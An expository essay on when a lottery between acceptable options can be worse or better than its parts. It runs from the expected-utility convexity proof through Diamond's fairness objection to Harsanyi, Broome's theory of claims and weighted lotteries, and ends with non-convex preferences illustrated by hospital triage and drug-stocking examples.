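# When a lottery between acceptable behaviours produces an unacceptable one

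## Why mixing acceptable options should be harmless, and what has to fail

In decision theory, a lottery, or mixture, is a choice that selects among options with stated probabilities. Courts use lotteries to pick juries, and medical researchers use them to assign patients in drug trials. Many AI systems also use them, drawing each output at random from a range of candidates. If every option in a lottery is acceptable, the lottery seems acceptable too. A short proof shows this, but only under assumptions that real standards of conduct often break.

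Suppose a hospital uses an AI system for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency and treatment. One common condition has two treatment protocols, A and B. The doctors have reviewed both and would be content for the hospital to use A for everyone, or B for everyone. The system flips a coin for each patient who arrives with the condition, and assigns A on heads and B on tails.

Something close to this happens with language models. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short hospital cases in which guidelines give little direction and doctors differ. They put each case to six models five times in the spring of 2025. In one case, the models had to decide whether a 72-year-old woman, whose bleeding ulcer doctors had just sealed, should restart her blood thinner before going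 home. Restarting protects her against a stroke, and waiting gives the ulcer time to heal. Three models mostly favoured restarting and three mostly favoured waiting, and two of the six split three runs to two. No one had designed the models to choose treatments at random, but language models generate text partly by chance, so when two answers are defensible, the recommended treatment sometimes changes from one run to the next. Those models are old now, but researchers still test for the effect. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, a study whose latest runs date from February 2026, put every case to every model ten times, because different users may get different advice for the same input.

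### The terms

An option is anything the agent could choose, such as protocol A. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action and draws one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), writes a deterministic policy as π: s ↦ a, one action a for each state s, and a stochastic policy as π(a|s), the probability of a in s. "Protocol A for everyone" is deterministic, and the coin is stochastic, with π(A|s) = ½. A deterministic policy can still treat two patients differently if it responds to some difference between them.

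We can judge a lottery ex ante, by the chances each person or option has before the draw, or ex post, by what actually happened. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates the difference with two equally deserving candidates for one place. A coin flip is fair ex ante because both have the same chance, but unfair ex post because only one gets the place despite their equal merit.

### Four things that "mixing" can mean

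The hospital could draw once for everyone, flipping a coin on Monday morning and using the chosen protocol for every patient from then on. Mixtures of policies are usually defined this way. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), for instance, the agent draws one policy at the first time step and follows it at every later step.

The triage system in the example instead draws afresh for each case. The two procedures are indistinguishable for any one patient, who has an even chance of A either way, but they differ greatly across the ward. With a hundred patients, the single draw guarantees that everyone gets the same protocol, while the chance that a hundred separate flips all come out the same is less than one in a billion billion billion.

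If a treatment runs over several days, the system could also flip again each morning. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines a "step mixture" of this sort: in each state, the new policy's probability for each action is the weighted average of the two old policies' probabilities. A patient may then get Monday's drug from A and Tuesday's from B, a course of treatment no doctor reviewed.

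Finally, the system could give everyone half a dose of each drug. This is averaging, which means carrying out a midpoint between two actions instead of picking one at random. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2015), in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, make the same distinction for investors. Splitting money equally between two assets blends their returns in every state of the world, whereas mixing two lotteries amounts to sampling one of them. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, says that a randomised choice "blends by making each probable".

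### The proof

Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is. The value of a lottery is then the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. For a lottery that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the formula

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

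In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms ranks lotteries exactly as this formula would, for some choice of utilities. Most of the axioms require her preferences to be orderly, meaning that she can compare any two lotteries and her rankings do not run in circles. The one that matters here is the independence axiom, which requires that adding the same chance of a third option to two lotteries does not change which of them she prefers. If a doctor prefers A to B, she also prefers "A on heads, C on tails" to "B on heads, C on tails". The rationale is that if the coin lands tails, she gets C in both cases, and if it lands heads, she gets A or B, and she already prefers A.

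Now say that an option is acceptable when its expected utility is at least some threshold t. The acceptable set is all the options, lotteries included, that meet this standard. Let A and B both meet it, and let a lottery pick A with probability p and B otherwise. Then

U(lottery) = pU(A) + (1−p)U(B) ≥ pt + (1−p)t = t.

So the lottery meets the requirement too. The acceptable set therefore contains every mixture of any two of its members, a property called convexity. Repeating the step adds more options to the mixture.

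Suppose the hospital values a full recovery at 100, a partial recovery at 60 and death at 0, and the doctors require at least 75. These figures are invented.

| | Full recovery (100) | Partial recovery (60) | Death (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 70% | 25% | 5% | 85 |
| Protocol B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 80 |
| Fair coin | 60% | 37.5% | 2.5% | 82.5 |

The coin's 82.5 lies halfway between 85 and 80. A biased coin would land elsewhere in that interval, and no coin can leave it.

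The same result follows from the independence axiom without any numbers. Suppose a benchmark treatment T is only just good enough, so that A and B are each at least as good as T. By independence, replacing A with T in the lottery between A and B does not improve the lottery, and neither does then replacing B with T. The result is a lottery between T and T, which is just T, so the original lottery was at least as good as T.

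Mixing whole policies works the same way as mixing single treatments. If an agent draws one policy at random and follows it, the mixture's value is the weighted average of the policies' values, as *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes for agents that cannot see the full state of their surroundings. Redrawing at each step is less safe. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that, in one well-behaved class of decision problems, an agent can pick at random among the actions of several optimal policies at every step and remain optimal, but policies that are merely acceptable have no such guarantee.

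A strict maximiser of expected utility would not flip the coin, since A is five points better. Zollman makes the general point that classical theory permits randomising only between options the agent ranks equally, and never requires it. A threshold is more lenient, but it keeps the attractive feature that judgements before and after the flip agree. The coin flip meets the threshold ex ante, and the protocol each patient receives meets it ex post.

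The proof also doesn't need all of expected utility theory. It is enough that a mixture is never worse than the worse of its parts, a property De Giorgi and Mahmoud call convex preferences. Betweenness, an axiom weaker than independence, guarantees this property under ordinary background conditions. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) states betweenness for financial risk as the condition that a mixture of two equally risky positions is exactly as risky as they are. Mixing can therefore be harmless even without independence, and it does harm only if the lottery is worse than both A and B.

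### What the proof assumes

There are at least six places where this can happen.

1. Only final outcomes count. If families mind that a coin chose the treatment, and the knowledge costs each patient 10 points, the coin's value drops from 82.5 to 72.5, which is below B and below the threshold.
2. A lottery's value is linear in its probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory of risk in which an agent may count a probability for more or less than its face value, and for some such agents a mixture is worse than either part.
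3. The system really carries out one of the options. If it averages them, the patient may get two half doses that together cure nothing.
4. The standard applies to the average. Suppose the hospital instead limits the spread in length of stay, to a standard deviation of three days: if A always takes two days and B always takes ten, each has no spread at all, and the fair coin has a spread of four.
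5. One evaluator judges. Let doctors score A at 90 and B at 50, let patients score them the other way round, and let an option pass if either group gives it 75; both protocols pass, but the coin scores 70 with everyone and fails.
6. The evaluator judges cases one at a time. "A for everyone" and "B for everyone" both treat like patients alike, and the coin does not.

An expected utility theorist can reply to the first of these that "recovery, after a coin chose the protocol" is a different outcome from "recovery, after a doctor chose it", and give it a lower utility. The formula then works as before. Zollman considers this move for a traveller who enjoys the suspense of a coin flip, and notes the drawback that the coin now leads to new outcomes instead of mixing the ones available without it. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the hospital's coin, because the options it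 covers are not the ones the doctors approved.

The fourth assumption also causes the opposite problem, because a standard based only on the average will pass some lotteries that contain an unacceptable option. A fair coin flip between A, worth 85, and a protocol worth 66 averages 75.5, just over the threshold, although half the patients get a treatment the doctors would have refused. Li and colleagues use the same standard as the proof, calling a policy "safe" when its expected total reward reaches a threshold, and they apply it separately to each episode of an agent's learning. Earlier work had applied it to the running total, which let good early episodes offset bad later ones. They object that a robot learning to walk should not come to harm in any episode, whatever its average.

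As for the sixth, a stochastic policy can be inconsistent even with a single patient. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) points out that a randomised classifier may treat the same individual differently if it classifies her more than once.

### Lotteries that are better than both parts

When the assumptions fail, a lottery can also do better than every option in it. Zollman retells a puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A professor driving home passes two identical barns and must turn after the second. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early 0, and never turning 1. At each barn, she cannot remember whether she has already passed one. "Always turn" gives her 0 and "never turn" gives her 1. If she turns with probability ¼ at every barn, she gets home with probability 3/16 and drives past both barns with probability 9/16, for an expected payoff of 9/8.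 The gain comes entirely from randomizing again at each barn. If she had flipped a coin once before setting out to choose between the two plans, her expected payoff could not have been higher than 1.

Disagreement among evaluators can have the same effect. If we rate each option in the fifth assumption's example by its score with whichever group likes it less, doctors or patients, protocols A and B get 50 each and the coin gets 70. Neither group's scores have changed, but this way of rating them moves the coin from below both protocols to above them.

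The best-known cases concern fairness. One is the economist Peter Diamond's example of a good that only one of two people can have, which Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) set out in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies the idea to algorithms. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small numerical example in which a classifier must give favourable decisions at the same rate in each group. Only two deterministic classifiers comply, one that approves everyone and one that rejects everyone, and each has a loss of ½. Because losses average, any mixture of them also has a loss of ½. Yet a randomised classifier complies with a loss of 3/8, so it must draw in part on rules that would each break the constraint on their own.

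Zollman's general objection to such lotteries is that an agent who strictly prefers the lottery to its parts is worse off by her own standards once she sees how the coin landed, and would like to flip it again. If the lottery is instead worse than both its parts, the agent should be relieved when the coin lands. After the flip, the patient is on treatment A or B, and the doctors approved both. Anyone who still objects must be objecting to the patient's situation before the draw, or to something that remains after it, such as the family's knowledge of how the hospital chose, or the fact that the patient in the next bed has the same illness but got the other treatment.

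## Fair chances: the argument that a lottery can be better than either option

A hospital has one donor kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Giving the kidney to Ann would be no worse than giving it to Bob. Many people nevertheless think that the doctors should toss a coin rather than simply pick one of them. If they are right, the lottery is better than either option, and the independence axiom fails. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, call this judgement Diamond Fairness. The economist Peter Diamond raised it in 1967 against a well-known argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one with the greatest total well-being.

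### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived a measure of social welfare, a weighted sum of individual utilities, from three assumptions. The first is that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The second is that the preferences of a social planner, an imagined chooser who ranks lotteries for the whole society, obey them too. The third is that the planner respects the Pareto principle: if one lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall.

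An example with two people shows where the sum comes from. Let W(a, b) be the planner's value for an outcome in which Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b. In one lottery, both get 1 on heads and both get 0 on tails. In another, Ann gets 1 and Bob 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each of them has an even chance of 1 either way, so neither has a preference, and by the Pareto principle the planner has none either. Since the planner also maximises expected value,

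½W(1,1) + ½W(0,0) = ½W(1,0) + ½W(0,1).

If we set W(0,0) to zero, then W(1,1) = W(1,0) + W(0,1). The value of Ann and Bob both having the good is the value of Ann having it plus the value of Bob having it, with no bonus for equality. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, remarks that we can read the theorem as an impossibility result for egalitarians, because a planner who accepts its assumptions cannot be even slightly averse to inequality in these utilities.

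### Diamond's coin

Now apply the sum to the kidney, counting it as worth 1 to whoever gets it.

| | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for sure | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob for sure | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

All three rows come to 1, so Harsanyi's planner has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought she did have a reason, because the coin gives Bob "a fair shake". He accepted the independence axiom for individuals' own choices and objected only to imposing it on the planner. The axiom implies that if Ann's getting the kidney is exactly as good as Bob's getting it, we can replace Bob with Ann in the tails column without changing the value of the coin toss. But after that change, Ann gets the kidney on both heads and tails, and Bob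 has no chance.

The rationale for the axiom is that only the side of the coin that lands up matters, which is hard to deny when a person is choosing only for herself. But when the two sides favour different people, the loser can care a good deal about whether the other side could have come up.

The economist Peter Hammond pointed out an awkward consequence of Diamond's position, which Fleurbaey retells. Suppose the coin lands heads. The planner is now about to give the kidney to Ann for certain, which she thought worse than a toss, so she should toss again, and then again. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that she may take into account that Bob has already had his chance, so a second toss would add nothing. This stops the regress, but the planner now needs a record of past draws and can't decide by looking only at what might still happen.

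### Equal chances and equal results

Bob's complaint about "Ann for sure" could be that he had no chance, or that he ends up with nothing while Ann has a kidney. Flipping a coin addresses only the first complaint. We can separate the two complaints by comparing the coin flip with the other lottery from Harsanyi's proof, in which Ann and Bob both win on heads and both lose on tails.

| | Heads | Tails | Equal chances? | Equal results? |
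|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for sure | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | No | No |
| Coin for one kidney | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Yes | No |
| Shared luck | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Yes | Yes |

The sum of expected utilities is 1 in every row. Someone who cares only about ex ante equality will rank the second and third rows equally, above the first. Someone who cares only about ex post equality will rank the first and second equally, below the third. Fleurbaey thinks that intuitively each row is better than the one above it. If so, neither kind of equality is enough alone. He mentions a proposal to score lotteries by a weighted sum of the two.

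Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, stress that the ex ante and ex post methods are both for use at the moment of choice, before the draw. The ex ante method measures how equal people's prospects are, while the ex post method measures how equal each possible result would be and then averages. In their example, one policy raises either Janet's or John's well-being by 900 units, with even odds, and another raises both by 400 for certain. Judged ex ante, the first policy is better because it is perfectly equal and has the larger total. Judged ex post, it is sure to put one person 900 units ahead of the other, which may be reason enough to give up 100 units of total well-being and choose the second. They favour the ex post method, and accept that it will sometimes reject a policy that gives everyone better prospects.

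The preference for shared luck is not stable either. If 1 stands for survival and 0 for death, the third row gives an even chance that both people die, and the first gives one certain death. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the decision analyst Ralph Keeney noted that many people prefer the smaller disaster even when it is more likely, so they would rank the first row above the third.

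Fleurbaey himself rejects Diamond's argument. His example is a sealed device with the winner's name inside. If the planner looked, she would know for sure whether Ann or Bob wins. Being impartial, she ranks these outcomes equally, so it cannot matter whether she looks. He argues that a spinning coin is much the same, since its starting conditions already settle how it lands, and that even with a truly random device she knows that exactly one person will win. The coin only creates the illusion that both can. He admits that choosing Ann for being the niece of the king's butler would be worse, so he supposes that an earlier coin toss picked her. Many of Diamond's supporters could then agree with him, because Bob has had his chance. They would still disagree about a planner who picks Ann with no toss and no bad motive.

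### Broome's theory of claims

Diamond reported an intuition without explaining it. The philosopher John Broome offered an explanation in papers from 1984 and 1990, and Piller reconstructs it in *Treating Broome Fairly*.

Broome begins with the reasons a person should receive some good. Some of these reasons are duties owed to the person, which he calls claims. A patient may have a claim to a doctor's care. If curing her would also please her employer, that is a reason to cure her, but not a claim of hers. Claims can come from need, rights or debts of gratitude, and Broome does not try to list every source.

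Broome holds that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. This requirement is purely comparative, so if two people have equal claims to some grain, giving each half is perfectly fair, and so is giving each of them nothing. Starving both is still wrong, because claims also ought to be satisfied, but that requirement is separate from fairness.

A kidney can't be divided, so at most one of two people with equal claims can have it. The only perfectly fair course is to throw it away. Broome says that a lottery falls short of this but provides "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" by giving each person an equal chance. Piller thinks critics have often misread him as meaning that a chance of a kidney is a small substitute for a kidney. Tossing a coin between Ann and Bob treats them equally in the procedure but unequally in the result. It therefore partly meets the requirement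 of fairness, even though Bob, if he loses, gets no part of what he has a claim to.

The last step is to weigh fairness against the total good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kidney does 10 units of good, giving it to someone outright involves 4 units of unfairness, and tossing a coin for it involves 2.

| | Good done | Unfairness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it outright | 10 | 4 | 6 |
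| Toss a coin | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Throw it away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin is better than either outright gift, as Diamond said. If the good at stake were worth only 1, the balances would be −3, −1 and 0, and withholding the good would be best. Piller gives the case of children who disagree about a family outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win the draw. Broome thinks that no formula can supply these weights and that we have to judge each case on its merits.

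The weighing matters most when the numbers on each side differ. Suppose a rescuer can save either five people or one, and all six have equal claims. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, explains that on Broome's theory tossing a coin is the fairest way to choose between the groups, because it gives the one person the same chance as each of the five. But saving the five does much more good, which can outweigh the fairness of the coin, so tossing it may not be what the rescuer should do.

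### A lottery between claims of 3 and 1

When claims differ in strength, Broome's principle leads to a weighted lottery. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, writes it as a formula. For a single indivisible good, a person's chance should be the strength of her claim divided by the total strength of all the claims. If Ann's claim has strength 3 and Bob's has strength 1, then

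Ann's chance = 3 / (3 + 1) = ¾, and Bob's chance = 1 / (3 + 1) = ¼.

With a divisible good, such as eight bushels of grain, the same fractions would give Ann six bushels and Bob two, so each would receive a share in proportion to their claim. The kidney cannot be divided, so only their chances of getting it are proportional. One time in four, Bob gets the kidney even though his claim is a third as strong as Ann's.

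The philosopher Brad Hooker found this hard to accept. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life, another person needs it to save a little finger, and a life is a thousand times more important than a finger. A draw weighted by importance would give you 999 chances in 1,000 and the other person one. Hooker thought it completely fair to give you the medicine without a draw, because your claim is stronger.

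Piller replies that a proportional lottery is fair as a procedure but risks an unfair result, and that the risk becomes more serious as the claims become more unequal. A crude measure of a result's unfairness is the strength of the claim that goes unmet. If Ann gets the kidney outright, a claim of 1 goes unmet. Under the lottery, the average unmet claim is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. The table shows the same calculation for two pairs of claims that Piller discusses, 51 against 49 and 90 against 10.

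| Claims | Unmet if the stronger wins outright | Unmet on average under the lottery | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 49 | 49.98 | 2% |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 90 and 10 | 10 | 18 | 80% |

In the first row, the lottery spares someone from losing a 49% chance and barely adds to the unfairness of the result. In the last row, the weaker claimant would lose only a 10% chance without a lottery, and holding one nearly doubles the unfairness of the result. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when claims are similar in strength, and notes that Broome himself recommended lotteries for claims that are equal or roughly equal. The case of 3 and 1 lies somewhere between, and the theory does not settle whether a lottery would be fair overall.

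Lazenby goes further. On his view, fairness in the result always comes first, and the fairness of a draw counts only between options whose results are equally fair. Ann, with her claim of 3, gets the kidney, and so would a patient with a claim of 51 against another's 49. Broome argued against this sort of view that if lotteries were right only for exact ties, the tiniest difference between two claims would outweigh all the fairness a lottery brings, and fairness seems too important for that. Piller likes the argument, but concedes that it would beg the question against Hooker, who denies that a lottery between nearly equal claims is fair. Lazenby's view doesn't affect Diamond's original case, because the claims there are exactly equal and so the fairness of the draw still counts.

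### Can anyone work out the weights?

In practice, the hospital would not have numbers like 3 and 1 for the strengths of the patients' claims. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*, argue that these strengths are almost impossible to calculate. Suppose Ann will die without the medicine. She should have better odds against someone who would lose a finger than against someone who would lose an arm, but it is unclear how much better. They conclude that fairness cannot require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, because it cannot require what we are unable to do.

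Sharadin gives three answers to this objection. First, only relative strengths matter, and sometimes we know those well enough. For example, if two people will both die without the medicine, their odds should be even, whatever a life is worth in absolute terms. Second, the objection would also rule out dividing grain in proportion to unequal claims, which requires the same numbers and which almost everyone accepts. Third, and this is his main point, being unable to follow a standard does not show that the standard is wrong. Few people know exactly how confident they are in anything, so few can update their beliefs precisely by Bayes's rule, but we approximate the rule instead of abandoning it.

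This is a good defence of Broome's principle, but it is less help to anyone who has to set the odds. If an agent gave someone a 20% chance because it had guessed the strength of their claim, the precise figure could easily hide the guess.

### Is a chance worth having?

A more basic objection is that a chance is of no use to someone who loses. According to Lazenby, the philosopher David Wasserman accepts in his 1996 paper "Let Them Eat Chances" that a lottery can have expressive value, as a fitting way to show that the claimants have equal status, but denies that it makes the distribution fairer. Lazenby replies that in a series of draws, the fact that one person has already had a losing chance seems a reason to give the next chance to someone else. It is a reason only if the first person received something by having that chance, and on the expressive view she did not.

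Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, argues that nobody has shown lotteries to be morally required. He first attacks the idea that a chance is a good in itself. Suppose a rescuer can save only you or a stranger. She will either toss a coin or save the person whose name she wrote down earlier, and for all you know either name is equally likely. If you care only about surviving, you have no reason to pay for the coin toss, because your prospects are the same either way. Counting the chance as a further benefit would be counting it twice. Piller can accept this, since on his reading Broome never treats a chance as a substitute for the good.

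Henning then considers the idea that a lottery is fair because it keeps bad motives out of the choice. Many other procedures do this too. For example, the rescuer could save whoever blinks next, or just pick someone without a reason. For public institutions, which may have to show that they are impartial, he suggests a quota. An institution that must save as many women as men has little room to favour either, and a quota, unlike a series of coin tosses, cannot result in mostly men being saved.

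Consent is the remaining possibility. If two people with equal claims to a car agree to toss for it, the result changes what each is entitled to, and the loser who then takes the car breaks an agreement. Without the agreement the toss changes nothing, so neither person can gain a right to the car by tossing a coin and winning. Two castaways at sea have usually made no such agreement, and to say they ought to agree because a lottery is fair assumes the point in dispute. Their agreement doesn't help either if they give it for fear of getting worse odds otherwise. Those who think lotteries are required believe that passing someone over without a draw wrongs them, so on their view the castaways would be consenting under the threat of a wrong.

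Henning thinks a lottery is permissible, quick and often a comfort to the person who has to choose, but he denies that we may blame someone who picks without one. If he is right, Harsanyi's planner was entitled to rank all three rows of Diamond's table equally, and the lottery in the kidney case is neither better nor worse than either option.

### Equal claims and the number of people saved

Broome's account of fairness compares people with one another. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* names four later writers who want a theory of fairness to also include a non-comparative kind. In rescue cases, this usually means caring how many claims the agent satisfies in total. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024) call this absolute fairness in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, and ask how far a lottery can respect it while still giving every person's claim equal influence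 on the draw. They directly criticise a lottery that the philosopher Gerard Vong designed for cases with overlapping groups.

One natural standard is that the largest groups together should have a better chance than all the smaller groups together. Suppose a rescuer can save either one group of 500 people or any one of 500 separate pairs. There are 1,500 people, each with an equal claim, so the large group gets a third of the probability and the pairs get two thirds. The rescuer will therefore most likely save two people when they could have saved 500.

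A weaker standard, that any larger group should have a better chance than any smaller one, also fails. Suppose that, of six people, a rescuer can save either any three of the first four or the last two. The last two hold a third of the claims, so they get a ⅓ chance of being saved. The four possible trios share the other ⅔, so each gets only ⅙.

Tank and colleagues therefore replace the pass mark with a graded measure, the expected number of people saved divided by the largest number the rescuer could save. The lottery over six people scores about 0.89, and the one over 1,500 people about 0.34. In the second case, giving every claim equal influence saves an average of 332 fewer people than the rescuer could save. One reply, available on Broome's theory, is that the total good can outweigh fairness, in which case the rescuer should probably not hold the lottery.

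### Writing fairness into the outcomes

Diamond's judgement is consistent with the axioms if we count the way of choosing as part of the outcome, as with the hospital's two protocols. Suppose an outright gift has a value of 0.7, because it is unfair, and a gift by lot has a value of 1. Then the coin's expected value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, which is more than 0.7, so the planner can prefer the coin without violating independence. Broome defended a version of this approach in 1991.

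Fleurbaey notes that if the description of an outcome may include the history behind it, the independence axiom "loses its bite", a problem he calls a classical dilemma. Someone who preferred one kind of draw on Tuesdays and another on Fridays could escape any charge of inconsistency by including the day in the description of each outcome. The axiom can rule something out only if there is a limit on which differences count. Broome's theory of claims suggests a limit, because it gives a reason to care whether a draw is fair but no similar reason to care whether it is held on a Tuesday. But then the theory of fairness determines which preferences are acceptable, and the axioms only restate its conclusions.

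The fuller descriptions also create a technical difficulty, because expected utility theory ranks every lottery over the outcomes, including those that yield one outcome for certain. One such lottery would give Ann, with certainty, "the kidney after a draw that Bob might have won", and no such option can exist. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that Diamond's judgement requires care in describing outcomes, but think it is an open question whether a given redescription avoids contradiction.

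### Which views can keep Diamond's judgement?

Bradley and Stefánsson take the judgement as given and ask what else a person who holds it must believe. They keep the Pareto principle but don't require the planner to obey independence. Suppose $100 can go to Ann, to Bob, or to the winner of a coin toss. If Ann and Bob are neutral about risk, an even chance of $100 is worth $50 to each, so by the Pareto principle the toss is as good as paying them $50 each. A planner who dislikes inequality might think that giving one of them $100 and the other nothing is only as good as paying them $40 each. She would then judge the toss better than giving the money to either outright.

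The answer reverses if the attitudes are reversed. If the planner is neutral about inequality, her figure is $50. If Ann and Bob dislike risk, an even chance of $100 may be worth only $40 to each. The coin is then worse than giving the money to either of them, although the two gifts are equally good. Bradley and Stefánsson call this judgement Diamond Unfairness. When Ann and Bob share an attitude to risk, the coin is better than either gift exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than they are to risk.

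| Combination of views | Is the coin better than an outright gift? |
|---|---|
| The planner values each result without regard to its chance, then aggregates | No, they tie |
| The planner applies expected utility or rank-dependent utility to society as a whole | No, they tie |
| Individuals have rank-dependent utility, and the planner weighs up their prospects | Only if she is more averse to inequality than they are to risk |
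| Individuals have chance-sensitive utility, and the planner does not favour inequality | Yes |

In rank-dependent utility theories, such as Lara Buchak's, an agent can give a probability less weight than its face value. If Ann and Bob each square their probabilities, an even chance of the kidney counts as a quarter of a kidney. The coin toss is then worth ¼ + ¼ = ½ in total, half the value of giving the kidney to Ann. A planner who disliked inequality enough could still prefer the coin toss, but Bradley and Stefánsson see no independent reason why her dislike should be that strong, and they call the assumption ad hoc.

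They favour their own theory, chance-sensitive utility, in which the chance of a good is itself valuable. Like money, chance can matter most to those who have little of it. If a 50% chance is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each of two patients, a coin toss is worth 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to one of them outright, so even a planner who only adds up benefits will toss the coin. They cite ambiguity aversion, the common preference for known odds over unknown ones, as evidence that people value chances this way. A less welcome consequence is that if Ann gains more from a chance than Bob does, because she is more willing to take risks, the best lottery may give her better odds.

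The combination that best supports Diamond therefore requires chances to be goods, which Henning denies. In his example, the coin and the name written down earlier give you the same prospect of survival, and it is hard to say what more the coin gives you. Broome's explanation avoids this problem by placing the value in how the doctors treat Ann and Bob, but it depends on both having a claim.

### Where the argument stops

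Suppose Ann's sister donated the kidney specifically for Ann. Bob's need is as great as before, but he has no claim to this kidney, so the formula for a weighted lottery gives him a chance of 0. Tossing a fair coin would give him a 50% chance of getting something that belongs to someone else. That chance would still be good for him, but this does not show that anyone may give it to him. The coin toss is unacceptable here because one of its two possible results, giving Bob the kidney, is unacceptable.

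Giving people equal chances can also wrong all of them. Piller imagines a lecturer who marks student essays by throwing dice. Every student has the same claim and the same odds, so the marking is perfectly fair in Broome's comparative sense. But each student's claim was to have someone read the essay, not to have a chance of a good mark, and the lecturer satisfies no one's claim by throwing dice.

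## Preferences under which a mixture is better or worse than its parts

A planner may prefer tossing a coin for a kidney to giving it directly to either patient, and so rank a lottery above both of its options. Other agents rank some lotteries below both options, for example because they dislike risk or because they have to order a drug before they know the result of the toss. The same test applies whatever the reason.

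### A test for mixtures

Let V be the number an agent assigns to each lottery, with higher numbers for the lotteries she likes more. Her preferences are convex if, for any two options A and B and any mixture of them,

V(mixture) ≥ min{V(A), V(B)}.

An evaluator's preferences are non-convex if she likes some mixture of two options, A and B, less than either one. If her preferences are convex, and A and B both reach a threshold t, then any mixture of them also reaches t. If she likes some mixture less than either option, and sets t at the lower of V(A) and V(B), she will accept both options and reject the mixture.

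Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, and let p be the chance of A. An agent who follows expected utility values the lottery at 8 + 2p. A second agent adds a bonus of 16p(1−p) for mixing, and a third subtracts the same amount. The adjustment is zero when either option is certain and largest when p = 1/2.

| Chance of A | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for mixing | 8 | 11.5 | 13 | 12.5 | 10 |
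| Expected utility | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Penalty for mixing | 8 | 5.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 10 |

In the first row, the fair coin is better than both options; in the second, it lies between them; and in the third, it is worse than both. With a threshold of 8, the first two agents accept every coin. The third accepts A and B, but rejects any coin that gives A a probability above zero and below ⅞. She accepts coins that give A a probability above ⅞, so an agent with non-convex preferences can still accept some mixtures.

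### When someone must prepare before the draw

A mixture can be worse than its parts even if nobody dislikes chance, because someone may have to act before the draw and be unable to adjust afterwards. Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, studied how this constraint shapes a person's preferences between risks.

Suppose a clinic can stock only one of two drugs, A and B, and must order it before a triage system prescribes one. Having the right drug is worth 10 and having the wrong one is worth 0. If the system always prescribes A, or always prescribes B, the clinic stocks that drug and gets 10. If the system flips a fair coin, the clinic has the wrong drug half the time whatever it orders, so the expected value is 5. If a policy must be worth at least 8 to be acceptable, always prescribing A and always prescribing B are both acceptable, but flipping the coin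 is not.

For a biased coin that gives A a chance of p, the clinic orders whichever drug is more likely, so

V(p) = max{10p, 10(1−p)}.

This falls in a straight line from 10 to 5 and then rises back to 10. Every coin that gives A a chance between 20% and 80% therefore falls below the standard of 8.

The clinic itself obeys expected utility. Once it has ordered A, its value is 10p, which is linear in the probability, just as the formula requires. The dip comes from choosing the best order for each coin. In general, if V(A) and V(B) are the values of the two options with the best preparation for each,

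V(mixture) ≤ pV(A) + (1−p)V(B),

because a single preparation has to serve for both results of the draw. This also explains how a clinic that follows the independence axiom in its own decisions can appear to violate it in its ranking of the system's policies. Adding a chance of B to a policy changes which drug it should stock.

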